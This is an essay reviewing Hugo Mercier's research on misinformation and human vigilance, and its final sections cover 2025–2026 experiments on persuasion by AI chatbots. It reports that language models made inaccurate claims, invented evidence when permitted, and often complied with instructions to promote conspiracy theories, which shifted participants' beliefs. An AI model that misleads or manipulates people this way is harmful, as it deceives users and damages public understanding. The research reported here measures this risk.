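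A weak point in this inference emerged in Mercier's debate with van der Linden. In 1998 the British physician Andrew Wakefield published a study, since retracted, that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Mercier relied on research about the United States to say that heavy media coverage had not reduced vaccination. Van der Linden said there had been a massive drop, and Borel and Rothschild confirmed in a fact check that British vaccination rates fell after the paper appeared. A permanent reluctance can explain why some parents always refuse, but it cannot by itself explain why more parents refuse in one country after a false claim.

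Mercier also distinguishes between intuitive and reflective beliefs. Intuitive beliefs come from perception or simple testimony, and people act on them without further thought. People may hold reflective beliefs just as confidently but act on them much less. An employee who sees the boss shredding incriminating documents will be frightened and probably keep quiet. But someone who believes that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 will often say so loudly in public, which would be reckless if he truly expected the agency to come after him. Such a belief can even benefit him by making him seem well informed or by proving his loyalty to a group that outsiders despise.

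Mercier told Wiblin that he had never found a great explanation for homeopathy's popularity in France, although he noted that it is painless, cheap and mostly used for minor complaints.

### Two objections to the evolutionary argument

Vigilance evolved among people who mostly knew one another, whereas a social media user meets claims from thousands of strangers. Mercier accepts that this mismatch, or "adaptive lag", has important effects, but he thinks the main one is that people reject too much. Many ignore even accurate hurricane warnings, and people who believe in conspiracy theories have usually heard the correct account and dismissed it.

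That is a good reply to anyone who thinks modern media make people believe everything, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, since people who reject an accurate account often keep believing a false one. It also does not solve the problem from the 2010 article. When Wiblin asked for a consistent weakness in human judgement, Mercier said that people fail to notice when many others are repeating a single source. Social media make that mistake easy. Mercier's partial answer is that, in experiments, enough people stubbornly ignore the crowd to stop an error from spreading.

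Another objection is that evolution protects people only from beliefs that harm them. A false belief about foreign policy or nuclear power usually does its holder no harm, so there is little evolutionary reason to expect people to avoid it. Mercier largely agrees, and told Wiblin that people are less vigilant when they personally have little at stake and that the resulting beliefs can have "really dramatic social consequences". He cited the fear of nuclear power, which helped push Germany and other countries towards closing reactors. Coal plants replaced the reactors, and thousands of people died as a result.

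This concession narrows what the theory can show, because most public worry about misinformation concerns votes, epidemics and climate policy, where one person's mistake mainly hurts others. People who are very hard to exploit for profit can still be wrong about all three.

The distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs also risks becoming circular if the only way to tell them apart is to see whether people act. The rioters who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 did act, at risk to themselves. Mercier answered that they already strongly supported Donald Trump and sought out media that told them what they wanted to hear. He conceded that earlier false reports played a role "at the margin".

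### Sacha Altay and the cost of sharing fake news

Sacha Altay began studying the subject as Mercier's doctoral student at the Institut Jean Nicod. He later moved to the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, and then to the University of Zurich. His experiments with Mercier extended the theory from what people believe to what they share. If listeners keep track of who has misled them, they should trust people less for sharing false stories.

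Altay, Anne-Sophie Hacquin and Mercier tested this in *Why do so few people share fake news?* (2022), which reports four preregistered experiments with 3,656 participants. They varied the mix of real and fake stories that a media outlet or an individual had shared, then asked participants how much they trusted the source. One fake story among real ones lowered trust more than one real story among fake ones raised it. Only sources that had shared no fake news were trusted about as much as mainstream media. Fake stories that suited the participants' politics also reduced trust.

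The researchers also asked participants what it would take for them to share a fake story. Most said someone would have to pay them, even if the story favoured their own side, and more so when their reputation was at stake.

These results help explain why most people share little or no fake news, but they are based on stated judgements about imagined situations. The penalty also depends on the audience recognising that the story is false. Mercier's account of reflective beliefs implies that sharing the story may improve someone's standing among people who all believe it.

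In three experiments with 904 participants, also published in 2022, Altay, Eduardo de Araujo and Mercier found another reason for sharing news. Participants were more willing to share stories they thought were accurate, but also stories that would be very interesting if true. They rated fake news as less accurate than real news and more interesting if true, but overall they still preferred to share real news.

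### Is it better to fight false news or build trust in reliable news?

If people see little false news and distrust much of it, eliminating it cannot make them much better informed. Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution, reached this conclusion with Altay and Mercier in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022) by simulating an "information score" that rises when people accept reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation.

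In its simplest form, the reasoning needs three quantities. Let *p* be the share of news that is false, *a* the share of reliable news that people accept, and *b* the share of false news that they accept. The score is then

(1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*.

If people stopped accepting false news, the score would rise by *p* × *b*. If they accepted slightly more of the reliable news, it would rise by (1 − *p*) times the increase in *a*. Because *p* is small, 1 − *p* is much larger than *p*.

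Suppose people accept 30 per cent of the false news they see. If 1 per cent of all news is false, getting them to accept none of it raises the score by 0.003, as does raising acceptance of reliable news by 0.3 percentage points. If 5 per cent is false, the equivalent increase is about 1.6 points. In simulations by Acerbi and colleagues, raising acceptance of reliable news by about one percentage point could do more good than reducing acceptance of misinformation to zero. This remained true, within plausible limits, when they assumed that misinformation also undermined trust in reliable news.

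The conclusion depends heavily on *p*. Both Mercier and van der Linden accept that outright fake news makes up between 1 and 5 per cent of news consumption. Van der Linden argues for also counting misleading material, such as facts taken out of context, and cites estimates of 20 or 30 per cent for misleading health information in people's feeds. If *p* were 25 per cent and everything else in the example stayed the same, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by ten points to match the benefit of ending belief in misinformation.

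The score also gives every item equal weight, although the harm from believing one false claim about a cancer treatment can outweigh the benefit of believing a dozen accurate football reports. The comparison doesn't account for the effort each approach would take. Persuading people to trust reliable news more, without also making them trust unreliable news, may be harder than correcting a particular falsehood.

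### The dispute with Ecker and colleagues

In *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2024), the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues disputed both the low estimates of how common misinformation is and the claim that it has little effect. They argued that it is common enough to matter under any reasonably inclusive definition, and that it affects important beliefs and behaviour.

In their reply *Misinformation is a symptom* (2026, listed by Mercier under 2025), Altay and Mercier agreed that nobody should ignore misinformation. They also accepted that it shapes the particular form a false belief takes, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism, but denied that it therefore causes people to refuse vaccines. In their view, polarisation and widespread mistrust lead people both to consume misinformation and to behave in the ways that others blame on it, so the two would occur together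 even if neither caused the other.

Tay, van der Linden and colleagues replied in support of Ecker's side in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (2026). They argued that mistrust makes misinformation attractive and that misinformation can then deepen the mistrust, so estimates of misinformation's total effect should include such indirect effects.

Altay and Mercier are right that a correlation between false beliefs and bad behaviour does little to prove that the beliefs cause the behaviour. But even if mistrust causes both, misinformation may also contribute, and the content of a belief can matter a good deal. A mistrustful parent who hears that a particular vaccine causes autism has a reason to refuse that vaccine. The fall in British vaccination after Wakefield's paper fits Tay and colleagues' account better. The general size of such effects is unsettled, because it is hard to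 separate the effects of years of exposure to misinformation from those of the attitudes that led people to seek it out.

The practical disagreement is partly about priorities. Mercier told Borel and Rothschild that fighting misinformation is not completely useless but should be nowhere near the top of the list for any extra public effort.

Darcy (2025) made a similar diagnosis and advised the French state on it in *Lutter contre la désinformation*, a policy brief from the Institut Jean Nicod dated 5 June 2025. Mercier was one of its five editors. Darcy describes disinformation (misinformation spread deliberately) as the visible tip of a larger information crisis, and says it is infrequent and has limited effects on behaviour. He criticises French policy for concentrating on who produces and spreads disinformation while neglecting what happens after people see it.

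Darcy sets out twelve measures. He is cautious about the popular ones aimed at individuals, including critical-thinking lessons and fact-checking, because badly designed versions can make people distrust reliable sources too. He expects more from changes to the information environment, such as delays before users can share a post, more control for users over their feeds, and stable funding for independent and local journalism. The most far-reaching measures address poverty, isolation and distrust of institutions.

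Support for good journalism fits the 2022 model well. On other points, Darcy worries more about human judgement than Mercier usually does. Darcy warns that debunking a false story can strengthen belief in it. But Mercier told Wiblin that researchers had documented perhaps two such cases, compared with dozens or even hundreds of experiments in which good evidence moved people in the right direction.

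## From vaccine chatbots to generative AI

Discussion changes minds better than one-way messages do, but it takes people's time. A doctor can address a parent's particular worry about a vaccine instead of giving every parent the same text, as a leaflet does. Before ChatGPT appeared, Mercier's group was trying to get some of the benefits of discussion from scripted chatbots, which give answers that people have written in advance. These chatbots do not use a large language model, the kind of generative AI behind present-day chatbots.

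### Chatbots that answer objections

*Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (2022), by Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, dealt with genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which many people distrust although scientists broadly agree that they are safe. Some participants received a control message, and others a short argument pointing out the scientific consensus. The rest received rebuttals of the most common objections, either all at once or through a chatbot that let them pick the ones most relevant to them.

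The consensus argument improved attitudes, and the rebuttals improved them much more. Attitudes improved most among people who were initially most hostile to GMOs. This fits the argumentative theory, which predicts that good arguments can persuade even people who disagree. But the rebuttals worked well with or without the chatbot, so the answers probably persuaded people, rather than the interaction.

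Altay, Hacquin, Chevallier and Mercier built another chatbot to answer questions about COVID-19 vaccines. According to ENS, they chose the questions from surveys on why people hesitate, and vaccine specialists approved the answers. The chatbot improved users' attitudes to the vaccines and their intentions to get vaccinated. CNRS's *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* reports that half of the people who used it later tried to persuade others to get vaccinated, and three-quarters of those said they drew on what they had learned from it. Some of them would no doubt have urged others to get vaccinated anyway. The participants were also younger and more educated than the general population.

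The group ran its largest test in schools. The trial's registration, copied in MedPath's *Testing The Effectiveness Of Two Interventions To Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy Among Adolescents*, explains why. Telling people about a scientific consensus has reliable but small effects, while discussion has larger effects but is hard to offer widely. Schools can spend several hours on the subject, with a teacher whom pupils usually trust, at the age when pupils become eligible for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer.

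Mercier and Pasquinelli (2025), in *Combattre l'hésitation vaccinale chez les adolescents*, describe a three-year, 79,875-euro project for pupils in the last year of French lower secondary school. Nearly 9,000 pupils in 399 schools took part, and the researchers randomly assigned whole schools to conditions. ScienceUpFirst reports that both class activities and a chatbot significantly improved attitudes to vaccination. Some other research had suggested that giving people more knowledge does little to change their attitudes. However, researchers can detect quite small improvements in a trial this large, and a better attitude does not always lead to vaccination.

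A different group has shown that a chatbot can affect vaccination itself. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a language-model chatbot with parents of middle-school girls. According to the Institut national du cancer, 7.1 per cent of parents in the chatbot group had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment within two weeks, compared with 1.8 per cent in the control group.

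### "Misinformation reloaded?"

After ChatGPT's release, public debate turned to fears that the same technology would worsen misinformation. Felix Simon, Altay and Mercier published a reply on 18 October 2023. Simon, the lead author, studies news and technology. He was then a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute and a research assistant at the Reuters Institute, where Altay had also worked, which is probably how the collaboration began. Simon had already praised *Not Born Yesterday*. The British government was about to host an international summit on AI safety, and in the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Fears about the impact of Generative AI on misinformation are overblown* (Simon, 2023), he said that moral panics should not drive the debate on regulation.

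In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) responded to three fears about AI, including that it would flood the internet with misinformation. They replied that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already cheap to produce and usually free to read, yet most people read very few. The main readers are a small, active group, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt ones. Because attention is finite, most additional misinformation will go unread.

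Another fear was that AI would make misinformation more convincing. Mercier and his co-authors pointed out that Photoshop has long made convincing fakes possible, but people who spread false stories often don't use it, perhaps because a polished image can look less authentic. Fact-checkers had more trouble with crude tricks, such as cropping a picture or presenting it out of context, than with AI fakes. AI could also help journalists improve reliable news. Mercier and his co-authors concluded that for misinformation to benefit overall, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news.

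That figure is roughly the ratio of reliable to false news in the 2022 model, so it depends on the same disputed estimate of how common misinformation is. If a quarter of news counts as misleading, the ratio is only three to one.

The third fear was that AI would tailor misinformation to each reader. Simon, Altay and Mercier replied that reaching people costs more than writing for them, and that AI does not make reaching them cheaper. Studies of political advertising targeted by personality had found small and inconsistent effects. Language models also had little information about their individual users.

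The authors drew most of their evidence from rich democracies with competitive media and accepted that the effects might be worse elsewhere. They did not oppose regulation, and they supported ways of tracing where images come from. They said little about the errors chatbots make by accident, because they saw no clear way for these to spread and seriously harm society. In a footnote, they set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots might pose as real people, form relationships with large numbers of users and then feed them misinformation. This now looks like the most important omission, because the strongest evidence since 2023 concerns conversations with chatbots.

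### What Mercier told Wiblin about AI

Mercier was more definite in his interview with Wiblin, saying, "I don't think we should worry." He added that he might be underestimating something, because he knew about misinformation but not much about language models. But he said that people who knew more had not yet described a danger he found plausible.

His main argument was that attention is the bottleneck. A propagandist can hire someone to write an opinion piece for a few thousand dollars, but getting more than a few hundred people to read it on Facebook costs far more. If an AI wrote a more persuasive political book than any human could, hardly anyone would read it, and those who did would probably have strong views already. He also thought that most of the possible improvement in writing had already happened, because he saw a larger gap between an untrained writer and a professional journalist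 than between a journalist and the best possible language model.

Mercier argued that reputation guards against fakes. Photographs can be faked, but people believe one in *The New York Times* because the newspaper would suffer if it turned out to be fake. He thought fake videos should not change this as long as some institutions vouch for what they publish. He expected AI to do more good than harm, for example by making automatic fact-checking affordable.

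Mercier made an exception for personal discussion. He suggested that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade many more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections. He also cited an experiment in which canvassers talked with people at home about transgender rights for about 20 minutes, with a small but detectable effect. But he found it hard to imagine how anyone could do this on a large scale. This is surprising, since his own group had built chatbots for this purpose. A language model removes the main limitation of a scripted chatbot because it can respond to objections that nobody prepared for.

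### Conversation, facts and personalisation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

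Conversation moved people 41 per cent further than a fixed 200-word message from the same model in one case, and 52 per cent further with another model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. This supports Mercier's view that discussion is unusually persuasive, but counts against his doubt that anyone could scale it up. The GMO study had found that rebuttals worked without any exchange, but its fixed text contained all of them, whereas a short message leaves out most of what a model can say in a conversation.

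The amount of information mattered a great deal. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and simply being as persuasive as possible. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. An imitation of the canvassing method Mercier had praised did worse than that basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

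Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no form of it added more than one point. The researchers had told some models what the participants thought about the issue and why, and trained others on details such as age and party. The 2023 essay had objected that models lacked such information. The effect was small even when they had it, which strongly supports the essay's reply to the third fear.

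The importance of facts also fits Mercier's view that people respond more to reasons than to psychological tricks. But many of the models' claims were wrong. The researchers rated 81 per cent of them as accurate overall, and the share fell when they pushed the models to be more persuasive. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when its instructions stressed information, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. False claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect, but they did not obviously put people off either.

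### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Participants chatted by text about British policy issues without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

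| Persuader | Average shift in attitude (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The gap between the debaters and the AI was also larger than the gap between ordinary people and the debaters, although Mercier, in his comparison of writers, had expected little remaining room for improvement.

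However, Mercier was talking about the quality of writing, and the AI won mainly by writing more. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. So Mercier may have been right that AI has no great advantage in making an argument of a given length, but he did not consider how many arguments it can fit into a few minutes.

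The advantage extended to behaviour. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, while the canvassers increased them by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new decision to donate. The AI's remaining effect shows that people were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Its small size suggests that a single conversation, even with a very persuasive AI, rarely produces a large and lasting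 change of mind.

The most awkward finding for Mercier, on vigilance, is that participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones. In the puzzles Mercier used to study argument, the problem contains everything a listener needs to check each step herself. But a chatbot's argument about immigration may rest on a dozen statistics she has never seen. She can judge whether they would support the conclusion if they were true, but she has to trust that they are.

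### Can AI argue people into conspiracy theories?

If people are good at telling strong arguments from weak ones, AI should persuade more easily when it argues for the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) cites Mercier's work for this prediction and tests it with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. A separate fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

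On average, the AI was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version had similar effects, and both versions were allowed to make up evidence.

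Other results gave more support to Mercier's view. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people shifted by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. The researchers had also chosen people with no settled view. Checking a claim against existing beliefs offers little protection when those beliefs are weak, and the experiment cannot show that AI would win over confident sceptics.

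Instructing the AI to use only accurate claims reduced its effect in favour of conspiracy theories to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the AI ended up arguing against the theory it was told to promote. But the AI could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which is harder for a fact-checker to catch.

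Costello and colleagues also asked 1,272 of the participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against the theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points. When the AI argued in favour, that share rose by less than nine points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically clear. Costello and colleagues link this to the finding by Altay, Hacquin and Mercier that sharing false news damages a person's reputation. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people may come to believe a claim and still hesitate to endorse it publicly.

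### From paid experiments to ordinary life

All these participants agreed to a conversation, and the researchers paid them. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get people to talk. Simon and Altay later wrote *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper on generative AI and elections, which Costello and colleagues cite on the difficulty of mass persuasion. Mercier did not co-write it, and he seems to have published nothing more on generative AI since 2023.

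The persuasion researchers accept much of this objection. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues described people's attention as a critical bottleneck, because the long, fact-filled conversations that work best may be the hardest to get people to have. According to the 2026 study, messages also vary far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. The policy conversations in that study typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would give an unknown campaign that much time.

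People do, however, give that much time to chatbots they already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Political campaigns and covert influence operations also reportedly use AI to hold text conversations, so part of the scenario in the 2023 footnote is no longer speculative. Mercier's argument about attention remains strong when applied to mass-produced articles, which none of these experiments tested, but it is much weaker when the user starts the conversation. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or fade, as the effect of a single conversation does.

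Reputation may also protect people less well in a private conversation. Mercier told Wiblin that competing newspapers keep one another honest because each can expose the others' mistakes. Rivals cannot read what a chatbot tells one user, so much depends on how its developer has built it. When Costello and colleagues instructed four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI usually complied, and belief rose by between 16 and 23 points.
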